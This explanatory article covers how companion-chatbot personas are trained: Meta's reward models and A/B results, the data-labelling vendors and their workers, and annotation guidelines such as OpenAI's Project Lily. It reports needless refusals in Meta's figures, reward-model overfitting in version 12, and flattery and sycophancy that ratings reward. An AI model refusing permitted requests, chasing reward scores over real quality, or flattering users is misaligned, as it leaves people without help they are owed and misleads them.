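Users seldom give a thumbs up to a clarifying question. They wait and reward the final answer, so the predictor gives long answers better scores than questions. This would be bad for Bea, who has to end with a question. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a chat, amid thanks and compliments, so flattery scores well. Romantic role-play and requests for images attract different proportions of positive and negative reactions, so a predictor can predict ratings well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.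 A user's good mood from earlier turns can have a similar effect.

Meta therefore kept only "continue" and "thumbs up", and used them as extra scores when selecting training examples. Workers' choices remained the main source of reward. Nie and colleagues explain that user behaviour stays noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the company can control which comparisons workers make and how carefully.

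### From scores to a new version

Meta used rejection sampling to turn scores into demonstrations. For each message from recent user traffic, a model generated several replies and the reward model scored them. The best reply became a demonstration if its score passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, for instance, a best reply scoring 1.9 would be kept, but one scoring 1.1 would not. Some of the replies came from a larger model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained in parallel but did not deploy because the smaller model was more efficient to run.

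Meta then used SFT to train the chatbot on these replies, mixed with safety data, examples of image generation and search, fixes for known faults, and data used to train the ordinary Llama assistant. Models wrote most of the character's new lines, and workers influenced them indirectly, through the scores. Meta followed this with a short round of DPO, which it treated as a patch for urgent safety and style problems.

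In the last stage, RL, Meta trained the chatbot to answer the latest message in real conversations, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. This improves one reply at a time, without simulating the rest of the conversation. Meta first used a form of DPO for this stage and later switched to GRPO, which learns from the scores of all the replies generated for a message. In a direct test, the switch raised one of the company's measures of engagement by about 1.5%.

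The age of the conversations mattered more. Meta trained the same starting model twice, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier ones. Users who got the first model engaged 10.6% more deeply than users who got the second. Ratings and conversations seem to become outdated quickly, as Meta had also noticed with the reward model for Llama 2.

The researchers wanted to concentrate RL on conversations that were difficult for the chatbot, and at first chose those with the lowest average scores. This gave them four times too much role-play and romance. Longer conversations received lower scores whatever their quality, as one might expect from a loss that never compares one conversation with another. The researchers switched to conversations in which different replies received very different scores, because the chatbot could evidently write both good and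 bad replies to these and so had something to learn.

Another experiment shows that habits can spread without raters' influence. The researchers deleted all emojis from the text the reward model read, so that emojis could not affect the score. The chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. A model tends to copy the style of earlier turns, and the training conversations contained emojis, so Meta had to clean the conversations as well as the ratings.

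### What changed over 15 versions

Before the public launch, Meta relied mainly on paid workers who compared new versions of the characters with old ones. They preferred each new version in 50.2% to 52.5% of cases. They also compared the characters with GPT-4o, a general assistant, and chose Meta's reply 37.4% of the time for version 3 and 46.2% for version 7, which was used in the launch.

After the launch, Meta could run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new version for a week while a control group keeps the old one. It measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engage at least once. Because depth excludes users who never engage, it can rise simply because casual users give up, so it means little without breadth.

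The table gives results for the eight versions released after the launch. Each win rate is the share of messages for which the pointwise reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Asterisks mark changes that are not statistically significant at the 95% level.

| Version | Release | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic |
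|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
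| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight models improved in both breadth and depth. In their own figures, each measure improved in seven models, but only six models improved in both, because breadth fell slightly for version 8 and depth fell for version 12. Counting only changes that are unlikely to be due to chance, four models improved in both.

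The researchers attribute some of these gains to images rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users request images, and the researchers credit this feature with that version's entire gain, a 1.7% rise in breadth. In version 10, characters began to send images without a request, which the researchers call the main cause of its improvement. The table also shows large effects for later versions, especially 11, 13 and 14, but it does not separate the effect of workers' ratings from the effects of fresher data, better algorithms and other changes.

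The characters also followed their descriptions more closely, but the fall in violations from 26.6% to 5.8% covers only versions 2 to 8. A language model judged the violations in conversations where internal users and experts mildly provoked the characters. On a broader set of conversations, the fall was smaller, from about 27% to 16%. The rise in instruction-following from 59.2% to 84.8% comes from IFEval, a general test of whether a model completes tasks that software can check, so it is weak evidence of whether Bea stays blunt.

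The share of replies with positive sentiment also rose, from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8. Preachy replies, which moralise or lecture the user, fell from 26.9% in version 3 to 18.6% in version 6, and the decline seems to have continued, based on a related measure. A language model judged both qualities. A cheerful average is an odd target for a model that also has to play gloomy and bad-tempered characters, even if it sounds like progress for a companion app.

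The evidence on emojis is contradictory. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp increase around versions 11 and 12, which they then corrected. Their appendix shows emojis in 27.8% of replies from version 1, 10.3% from version 9 and 16.7% from version 12, with no measurements after that. Their figures for needless refusals also conflict. The text describes a fall from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic, whereas the appendix gives 48.8% for version 9 and 20.4% for version 15. Refusals became less common in both accounts, but the size of the change is uncertain.

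Some faults were easier to identify. Whichever character was speaking, "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" were almost as common. Software that removed such phrases from the training data cut them by 60%. Characters also answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and the reward model made this worse by favouring English replies. New demonstrations and extra comparisons reduced these failures from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

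The training weakened other skills. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems in MATH, a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta used as its baseline. By version 14, the score had risen to 58.7%.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was the most successful of the series by the reward model's scores on user traffic, beating version 11 70.7% of the time. But the depth of user engagement fell by 2.9%, and its breadth did not change. On internal traffic the win rate was only 43.7%, so the reward model scored version 12 below version 11 there.

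Nie and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited set of replies, and its scores are reliable only for similar ones. RL trains the chatbot to produce whatever replies score highest. If this training goes on too long, the chatbot produces replies unlike any the workers judged, and their high scores may be mistakes. The win rate then rises while the conversations get worse. This explanation fits the numbers, but the researchers describe no experiment that isolates the cause.

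Meta responded with a rule of thumb that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large difference between user traffic and internal traffic is a warning. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 respected these limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. It also produced the largest rise in breadth of any version. A strict cap would have blocked it, along with version 11, which was also over the limit and did very well with users.

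The difference between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly. It was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for all the others. But one failure isn't enough to establish how large a difference signals a problem. The more dependable lesson is that the final evaluation of a chatbot should not rely on the reward model used to train it.

### How far people agree on what is engaging

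Meta also tested the ratings themselves. Three workers independently judged the same pairs of replies from user traffic. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the results: only the pairs on which all three agreed, all the judgements including the contradictory ones, or one randomly chosen judgement per pair. They tested each model on single random judgements and on unanimous pairs. These are the results for the pointwise model:

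| Training data | Accuracy on single judgements | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these judgements | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on the workers' ratings barely changed accuracy on single judgements but raised it by about four points on unanimous pairs. The single judgements alone would have made the ratings look worthless. The pairwise model showed the same pattern, with a best result of 61.5% on single judgements and 72.9% on unanimous pairs.

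The choice of training data hardly mattered. If one worker picks the funnier reply and another the kinder one, their differences partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, and the reward model learns the preferences the workers share. A company can therefore buy one judgement per pair for training and spend the money it saves on a smaller, triple-checked test set. This applies to sincere disagreement, not to random or hostile ratings.

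The unanimous pairs are also an imperfect standard, because three people choosing at random would agree on a quarter of all pairs, and Nie and colleagues do not report how often their workers agreed. The workers who rated replies for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models that predicted those workers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of workers whose ratings were not used in training with 69.6% accuracy. The InstructGPT workers were judging how well a reply carried out a request, which is easier to agree on than whether a character is fun to talk to.

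Although new people made only a small difference to InstructGPT's reward models, new conversations made a large difference to Meta's. The next table shows how accurately four successive reward models predicted workers' choices in interactive annotation, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each column is a batch of test conversations.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October 2024 batch | November 2024 batch | December 2024 batch |
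|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each model did reasonably well on batches it had been trained on but barely better than chance on later ones. The drop was smaller with static annotation, from about 73% on familiar batches to between 55% and 62% on new ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that interactive conversations shift more from month to month. They stress that each update improved the model on the new batch without making it worse on the old ones, which they credit to keeping the annotation guidelines largely unchanged.

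That is good news for a company that can afford fresh ratings every month or two, but it casts some doubt on the idea that the reward model has learned what makes conversation engaging. If it had, what it learned in September should have helped somewhat in October. Most of what it learned seems to have concerned the particular replies of one version of the chatbot, such as a joke that people enjoyed in September but were tired of by November. The comparisons may also have become harder as obvious faults disappeared, which would lower accuracy on new batches even if people's tastes stayed the same.

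### What "engaging" measures

A worker who chooses the more engaging reply is usually guessing what somebody else would enjoy. A user who writes back within ten minutes may be delighted, or may be arguing or correcting a mistake. Breadth and depth measure how much people use the characters, regardless of why. These measures usually overlap enough for Meta's process to work, but in version 12 they did not.

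None of them measures whether the conversations do people any good. Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but report no measure of well-being. When depth rose by 19.4% with version 13, some users may have had more fun, and others may have slept less or seen fewer friends. A week-long A/B test of activity would count all of these outcomes as successes.

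*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) used simulated users to compare the effects of rewarding a chatbot for different kinds of user behaviour. Rewarding it only for the length of users' messages raised all the measures of distress, and the simulated users brooded on their problems. Long messages can be a sign of distress as well as engagement. Rewarding a balanced mix of signals avoided the failures that came from rewarding a single one. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, so the result doesn't show how much distress a product like Meta's causes, but it is a reason to measure distress in real conversations.

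A company could ask its raters a different question. Thoppilan and colleagues deliberately separated how interesting a reply was from how well it kept the user talking, and rewarded only the first. They also admitted that their safety labels could not capture slow effects, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot. No question would let a worker who sees only one conversation detect these effects.

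The answers also depend on who the company asks. Google published the ages, education and ethnic backgrounds of LaMDA's raters, and acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented. Nie and colleagues call their raters "trained annotators" and thank a colleague for finding the vendors that supplied them. They do not say how many raters there were, where they lived or what they earned.

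## The firms and workers who supply the data

Few developers publish more about their raters than Meta does. Outsiders learn about these workers mainly from journalists, lawsuits, a union's survey and the workers' own accounts. Many of the workers could lose their jobs for talking.

### From developer to worker

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge, reposted in full on another site as *你可能會是下個目標* ("You might be the next target", 2026). One of them, whom he calls Katya, answered a LinkedIn post from a company named Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, a data vendor, where an AI called Melvin interviewed her on camera. A few weeks later she joined a project on which hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal replies and checklists for judging replies. Workers elsewhere then reviewed their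 work. Her managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for.

The developer knows which model the data will train and finds out whether it helped. The vendor knows the developer's name and requirements but often doesn't know how long the work will last, because the developer may be unsure what it needs or may be comparing prices. A senior employee of a large vendor told Dzieza that developers "want to keep us in the dark". A recruiter like Crossing Hurdles advertises a job title and a rate but typically leaves out the developer's name, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*.

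Workers see their own tasks and a codename. If they work out who the client is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. Some are so afraid of a slip that they invent codenames for the codenames to use in public forums, such as "Poe" for a project named "Raven". Ernest, a former online tutor, marks to the millisecond when people start and stop speaking in short audio clips. He guesses he is helping a chatbot converse more naturally, because in some clips a person says "I see" to a chatbot.

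Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, thinks this secrecy also keeps wages down. He told Dzieza that raters can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done. The secrecy may also affect the ratings. A rater who doesn't know whether Bea Holloway, the blunt coach, will appear in a fitness app or a companion app has to guess how harsh her replies can be.

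Projects also stop and start without warning, which Dzieza traces to the way developers work. A developer might find that its model is weak at chemistry and order data from a vendor. The vendor's chemists produce a batch, then wait while the developer sees how it affects the model. The next order may have different instructions that make each task slower than the vendor assumed when it set its price, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to hurry. The developer may also decide that it has enough data or move to another vendor. Character models probably need repeated fresh batches too, since Meta's ratings went out of date so quickly.

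### Four ways to find workers

| Arrangement | How people get in | Usual pay | Contact with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd platform | They register, and may take a short test | Per task | Written instructions, sometimes messages |
| Vendor of screened contractors | They pass an interview or a test of skill | Usually hourly | Through the vendor's managers, often without knowing the developer's name |
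| In-house staff | They apply to the developer | A wage or salary | Direct |
| Small specialist vendor | The vendor picks people for each project | Varies | Through the vendor |

Open platforms such as Mechanical Turk suit short tasks that many people can do. Some vendors also pay by the task. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India who annotated data for Invisible Technologies, had to compete for assignments and earned more when she completed more tasks. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, she said the work exhausted her and usually paid less than her journalism.

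Mercor is the most prominent vendor of screened contractors. It began in 2023 as a site that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies, and switched to training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor was valued at $10 billion in 2025 and says that about 30,000 people work through it each week. Its competitors include Surge AI, which runs a platform called DataAnnotation, and Scale AI, which runs Outlier and claims more than 700,000 graduates. Workers with no project at Mercor also sign up with Alignerr or Handshake, an early-career job site that has entered the same business.

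Some of these vendors' projects bear directly on a chatbot's persona. Katya's second job was to judge conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, partly on whether the tone was appropriate. Many of the users were apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. One advertisement asked for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor" who could explain the jokes logically. A Texan with a master's degree in divinity taught voice models to respond with suitable feeling, so that a user whose dog had died would hear a different tone from a user planning a trip. Much of what the vendors sell, however, has little to do with a chatbot's manner. Bankers and lawyers, for example, write the documents of an imaginary company so that others can test a model on them.

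Some developers hire trainers themselves. Khaleda Khan, a young Canadian journalist, worked for six months at xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. She corrected unnatural phrasing and problems with tone, checked Grok's facts, and worked on its Hindi and Urdu. She described the job to the Reuters Institute as "being an editor of a robot" and said that many of her colleagues were writers. The job paid better than journalism, but xAI did not renew her contract. Inflection had earlier hired people it called "teachers" to train its chatbot Pi.

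An in-house trainer can, in principle, ask the researchers what they consider a good reply. A contractor whom Dzieza calls Chris said that people who asked for guidance on one Mercor project received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the words "Use your judgment".

### What is known about Character.AI

Small vendors take on work that is too unusual or too limited for a big contract. In November 2023, one of them, Pareto.AI, announced that its workers would help fine-tune the models of Character.AI, whose users create characters and talk to them. The press release, *Character.AI Joins Forces with Pareto.AI to Improve Conversational AI Models* (2023), quotes Romal Thoppilan, a founding researcher at Character.AI and the lead author of the LaMDA paper. He said Pareto had been most valuable for "non-conventional or experimental projects", and praised it for good data "with minimal commit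 and transparent costs".

The press release does not show whether Pareto's workers did the same jobs for Character.AI as crowdworkers had done for LaMDA. It names no tasks and gives no number of conversations or workers and no rates of pay. It does say that Pareto began in 2019 by employing mothers who work at home as virtual assistants, and that the deal would create jobs for women. It is also an advertisement for a vendor with a team of just over 100 and more than 600 clients. "Minimal commit" lets a customer order a little work and then stop, so a worker's job may not last long.

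Character.AI's statements about its own models add little. In August 2024, the company said it would make more use of other developers' models and devote more resources to post-training (quoted in Willison, 2024). A year later, it was using feedback from its users to help adapt open-source models for coherence, novelty and emotional intelligence, according to *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025). *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the company's in-house family of models, Kaiju, starts at 13 billion parameters and stores numbers in a compact form to run faster. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Kaiju as designed for engaging conversation and efficient serving.

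The public record shows that Character.AI used Pareto's workers for some projects by late 2023 and later used feedback from its own users. It doesn't show who wrote the example conversations or whether paid workers' ratings counted for more than users' ratings, so any claim about how far paid workers shaped the company's characters is a guess. If users' ratings counted for more, Character.AI would have had to deal with the same flaws in user feedback as Meta.

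### Pay at the large vendors

Mercor told CBS News that the AI training jobs it recruits for pay an average of $105 an hour, but individual rates vary widely. The examples below include figures from *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a January 2026 Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Mint, and from Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*.

| Work for Mercor | Hourly rate | Reported by |
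|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry expert | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | Mint |
| Poet | up to $150 | Mint |
| Holder of a PhD, on a philosophy project | $55 | Vermes |
| Generalist who checks AI search results | $50 | CBS News |
| Video editor who captions and rates clips | up to $45 | Mint |
| Person who tags Instagram videos | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

CBS News does not report how Mercor calculated its average, and the method could make a large difference. For example, a vendor might have one project with 5,000 people at $16 an hour and ten projects with 20 people each at $200 an hour. Its average hourly rate would be about $183 across projects but only about $23 across workers. A few highly paid specialists can therefore raise the reported average far above what most workers earn.

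Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, was one of about 5,000 people who tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025, Mercor told them that the project was ending early, removed them from its chat system, and invited them to a new project at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. At least one supervisor acknowledged the problem, writing that Mercor would not actively hire in those states but that anyone already on the project could continue at $16.

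### Getting in and staying in

Applicants to Mercor usually speak to an AI interviewer, and a small percentage must share their screens while showing their work. Katya's offer also required a background check and monitoring software. AI interviews cost the vendor so little that it has no reason to limit them, and it can keep far more approved people waiting than it needs. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three.

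The contract can also deter people. According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), Laura Kittel, an academic, understood Mercor's contract to let its clients use her existing and future papers for free if they were useful. She tried to change the wording, but Melvin replied that she could not. Mercor says the clause covers only work that people choose to use.

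Mint reports that a project can last for weeks or months. Some are much shorter. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined and then cancelled it. The PhD holder in the table lost her project after two weeks. A linguist had steady work for a year, until the models improved so much that he could rarely find a question they got wrong. He had been without a project for five months when he spoke to Dzieza.

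While people work, a program called Insightful records their activity to the second. Mercor can deduct time the program classes as unproductive, and people who stop typing for a few minutes get a message asking whether they have been working. Vendors say they need such software to count hours and to stop people from using AI to do their tasks. Chris feared losing his place if he took too long. He switched the program off while he read instructions and again whenever he passed the target time, and finished the work unpaid. The task would then appear in the vendor's records to fit the time allowed, making the target look reasonable for the next person. A tight target also encourages people rating a character to read the last reply and skip the conversation before it.

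Contractors for Surge AI can lose their work without being told. They log in and find no tasks on their dashboard, which happens so often that they call it "the dash of death". It happened to the Texan who trained voice models on emotion. The support button had also stopped working, and he never learned why he lost the work.

### How vendors and workers explain the same facts

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said on a podcast that the most important thing in this market is to have excellent people and treat them "incredibly well". Early recruits told Dzieza that Mercor did treat them well, paying more than other firms and providing human supervisors who answered questions. Former managers in the industry told him that vendors often begin this way and become harsher as they compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) similarly concludes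 that high rates and remote work hide a system in which even elite workers are expendable.

Other workers are satisfied. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter, spends 30 hours a week on Mercor projects that teach chatbots to write fiction, and compares the work to watching a student improve. An anaesthesiologist told CBS News that models need expert knowledge and that he isn't worried about his own job. Dzieza also met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. The satisfied workers mostly have scarce skills or other income, while the unhappiest tend to be those who need the next project to pay the rent.

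Mercor does not dispute that projects can pause or end at any time. A spokesperson told Dzieza that this is the nature of contract work and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That is a fair answer to anyone surprised that a project ended, but it doesn't address the cases of Lindsay, who was doing the same job for 24% less, or Chris, who was working without pay.

Courts may have to settle part of the disagreement. Mercor faced three class actions within about six months, and Surge AI and Scale AI faced similar suits. Scale is settling the ones against it. The suits contend that vendors control workers so closely that the workers are employees rather than independent contractors, and so have rights to things such as overtime pay. In one suit, a man says he accepted a project without knowing what it involved, then found he had to record himself reading sexually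 explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform.

### A survey of US data workers

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) provides some numbers on how common these conditions are, which interviews can't establish. TechEquity, an advocacy group, and the union's branch for workers at Google's parent company surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. Most of the respondents' work reaches the big technology companies through layers of contractors.

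The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% of respondents received any pay for that time. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

Among the respondents, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, a quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Vermes adds that 22% had experienced homelessness, which she attributes to low wages.

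The most worrying result for data quality is that 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. Among those with a target time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers may exaggerate such problems, particularly to a union, but they are also best placed to know when they are guessing.

A sample of 160 is too small for precise national figures, and the union has an interest in organising these workers. The sample also includes people who rate Google's search results, so it does not describe only chatbot trainers. The results are compatible with Mercor's average of $105, since specialists on short contracts and search raters work in different parts of the same industry.

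The Communications Workers of America conclude that US data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. This is plausible for job insecurity and poor training but much less so for pay, since 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that data labelers often earn just a few dollars a day.

### Playing companions in Kenya

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained as an air cargo agent in Nairobi but found no work in aviation. He took a job labelling data at Sama, an outsourcing company. It paid too little to support his family, so he also began working as a "text chat operator" for New Media Services. He tells the story in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (Asia, 2025), written for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers document their own conditions. He also interviewed seven colleagues.

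The advertisement described the work as "interactive and creative communication" with customers, but Asia held romantic and sexual conversations under invented identities, usually with three to five personas available at once. On the same day he might be Jessica, a 24-year-old lesbian student in California, and Joe, a 30-year-old gay man in Florida. Several operators shared each persona across shifts. Before answering as Jessica, he read what she had already said about herself so that the customer would not notice the change of writer.

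He earned $0.05 for each message that met a minimum length. Applicants had to type at least 40 words a minute. The company measured how fast he replied and how well he kept people talking, and he could not refuse or skip a conversation. He also could not share any true details about himself in the chats.

Asia suspected that some customers took him for an AI companion, because they asked whether he was real or tested him with questions that seemed meant to expose a bot. After reading about such companions, he came to think that the company was probably using his messages to train one. He then wondered whether he was impersonating one for customers who believed they had bought an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. The company never explained. It recorded every message, and a second system seemed to hide from customers when one operator took over from another. These practices are consistent with his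 suspicions, but an ordinary paid chat service might also use them to monitor its staff and keep its customers.

In his preface he says more firmly that he was "impersonating and training AI companions", and 404 Media presents him as the human labour behind AI sex bots, but his detailed account supports a weaker claim. Brown, in *Are NSFW AI Companions Actually Just Exploited Workers in Developing Countries?*, points out that nobody has identified the services on which his messages appeared, and that no direct evidence links Replika or Character.AI to this kind of work. If a developer did train a model on such chats, the demonstrations would come from people paid to prolong conversations and give false accounts of their lives.

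The work harmed Asia whatever the answer is. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from telling his wife what he did at night, and she thought he was fixing servers. When the platform once asked him to prove that he was not a bot, he insisted that he was a real woman. He told 404 Media that months of this work, on top of days spent annotating pornography, left him with insomnia, post-traumatic stress and sexual difficulties. A colleague's partner left and took their two-year-old son.

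Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay, mental health care and less restrictive confidentiality agreements. He wants companies to disclose the connections between chat services, dating platforms and AI companions. He could then also learn what his own messages were for.

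## How instructions to workers define the character

Workers receive the client's instructions even if they never learn its name. These annotation guidelines are written rules for what counts as a good reply, and workers use them to apply the company's general wishes about a persona to particular sentences.

### From a wish to a rule

A company starts with a statement of how it wants its assistant to behave, which it may publish or keep private. The statement might say that the assistant should be "warm but not flattering", but workers can't use that phrase to rate replies until someone decides how much sympathy is enough and when praise becomes flattery. The company's staff therefore write guidelines for the workers, often with a rating scale and a list of faults, and add sample replies, each with the correct rating and the reason for it.

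Once the work begins, the company or its data vendor checks it. A supervisor re-rates some of the replies, sends comments to workers whose ratings differ from the supervisor's, and may drop workers whose ratings keep differing. If many workers disagree about the same kind of reply, the guideline may be unclear, and the staff rewrite it. The ratings that pass these checks become training data.

Small rules can matter a great deal. LaMDA's raters had to answer no when in doubt, so a joke they were unsure about counted as dull.

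Audits also can't show if the supervisor has misunderstood the original wish, because they only measure whether workers agree with the supervisor. If the supervisor treats all praise as flattery, workers who want to stay on the project will learn to do the same, and the chatbot will turn out colder than anyone at the meeting wanted.

### Two careful readings of one reply

A student writes, "I failed my exam." An invented chatbot answers:

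> I'm sorry. That's a hard result after all the work you put in. You obviously care about this subject, and that will get you through the resit. When is it?

Two workers rate this reply from 1 to 7 under the instruction "Be warm, but do not flatter." The first gives it a 6 because it opens with sympathy, encourages the student and ends with a practical question. The second gives it a 3 because the student never mentioned working hard or caring about the subject, so the chatbot made up both compliments. It also made a promise it can't keep.

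Both workers have read the reply closely and followed the guideline. They disagree about whether flattery means excessive praise or praise without evidence, and the guideline doesn't specify which.

The company could add a sentence: "Praise only what the user has described." Suppose workers compare the reply above with a plainer one, "I'm sorry. When is the resit?" Before the change they split evenly, and afterwards 80% choose the plainer reply. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in scores that gives the lowest average loss is

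> gap = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of workers who choose the plainer reply. The change in the guideline therefore widens the gap from 0 to about 1.4 in favour of the plainer reply, and RL will teach the chatbot to stop inventing compliments.

The new sentence causes problems in other cases, though. If a user writes "I'm useless", the kindest answer may be to disagree, but the user has described nothing to praise. Workers who apply the rule strictly will mark down an answer that disagrees, so the company needs to add an exception with its own examples.

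### Project Lily

OpenAI's current guidelines for ChatGPT became public in September 2026, when *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for 404 Media, described leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels, the rating system and real users' prompts. In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read people's conversations with ChatGPT and judge possible replies to improve its ordinary answers. OpenAI separately reviews some chats after detecting that a user is planning to hurt somebody.

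A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and works through three stages:

1. Read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. Summarise what the user seems to be asking ChatGPT to do.
3. Rate and critique a set of replies that ChatGPT has generated to that prompt.

International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* adds that the ratings run from one to seven.

The summary makes the contractor choose an interpretation before judging anything. This is sensible because "I failed my exam" could be a request for comfort or for a study plan, and a reply can only be good for one of these. It also means that two contractors may disagree at the second stage, before they have thought about tone.

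Under one guide, replies should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves contractors largely to decide how much warmth is appropriate. The list of faults is more specific. Contractors mark replies down for sycophancy, a particular concern for OpenAI because several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides. Contractors also look for patronising language, too many emojis and "AI-speak", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

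Other rules stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as human. It may say "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Google's workers, by contrast, had left LaMDA's stories about baking cakes uncorrected. Banning "I know what that's like" also limits how a chatbot can show warmth. People often console each other by mentioning a similar experience, so the chatbot has to say something else, such as "That sounds exhausting."

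These rules suit an assistant persona but would harm many others. Bea Holloway, the retired coach, should mention the athletes she has trained. A contractor who moved from Lily to a character model and kept applying the same rules would mark Bea down for staying in character.

Tom's Hardware reports that Lily's contractors flag obvious mistakes but otherwise do not grade factual accuracy. The guide still asks for accurate help, and other teams presumably check facts. Separating the two jobs has a risk, because tone and accuracy can affect each other. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes research in which training chatbots to sound warmer made them less accurate. A Lily contractor looking only at manner could give a high rating to a reply with a subtle medical error.

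OpenAI recruits some of the contractors through Crossing Hurdles and pays them through Mercor, the two firms Katya dealt with. The work pays more than $50 an hour. One contractor called it "very rote" and said that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. Frequent changes are to be expected when each new rule exposes another exception, but they can damage the data. If emojis were acceptable in March and a fault in June, a reward model trained on both months' ratings will learn a compromise that matches neither version of the guidelines. A developer can avoid this by recording which version applied to each rating and discarding ratings made under old versions.

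None of the reports explains how OpenAI turns the ratings into a training signal. One contractor's 5 may be another's 3, so a simple average would partly measure how strict the contractors are. Comparing only replies that the same contractor rated for the same prompt would remove this problem, because a strict contractor and a lenient one can still rank the replies the same way.

### What Lily's contractors see and what users knew

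Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. Memories are notes ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations. The summary describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include other personal context, such as where they live. Cox, who saw the material, reports a summary for only some conversations, though International Business Times states that every conversation has one.

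The summary could help a contractor judge tone. A joke about exams might suit a student who has been joking with ChatGPT all week and upset one who has been talking about panic attacks. Such details also show the contractor much more about the user than the prompt alone does.

OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers. On its page about the model, OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers or private references, and that it can remove too much or too little, especially from short texts. A user who writes "my sister, the only vet on the island" has given no name or address, but many people could identify the sister. Under the guide, contractors must escalate the task if personal information or a possible safety problem gets through.

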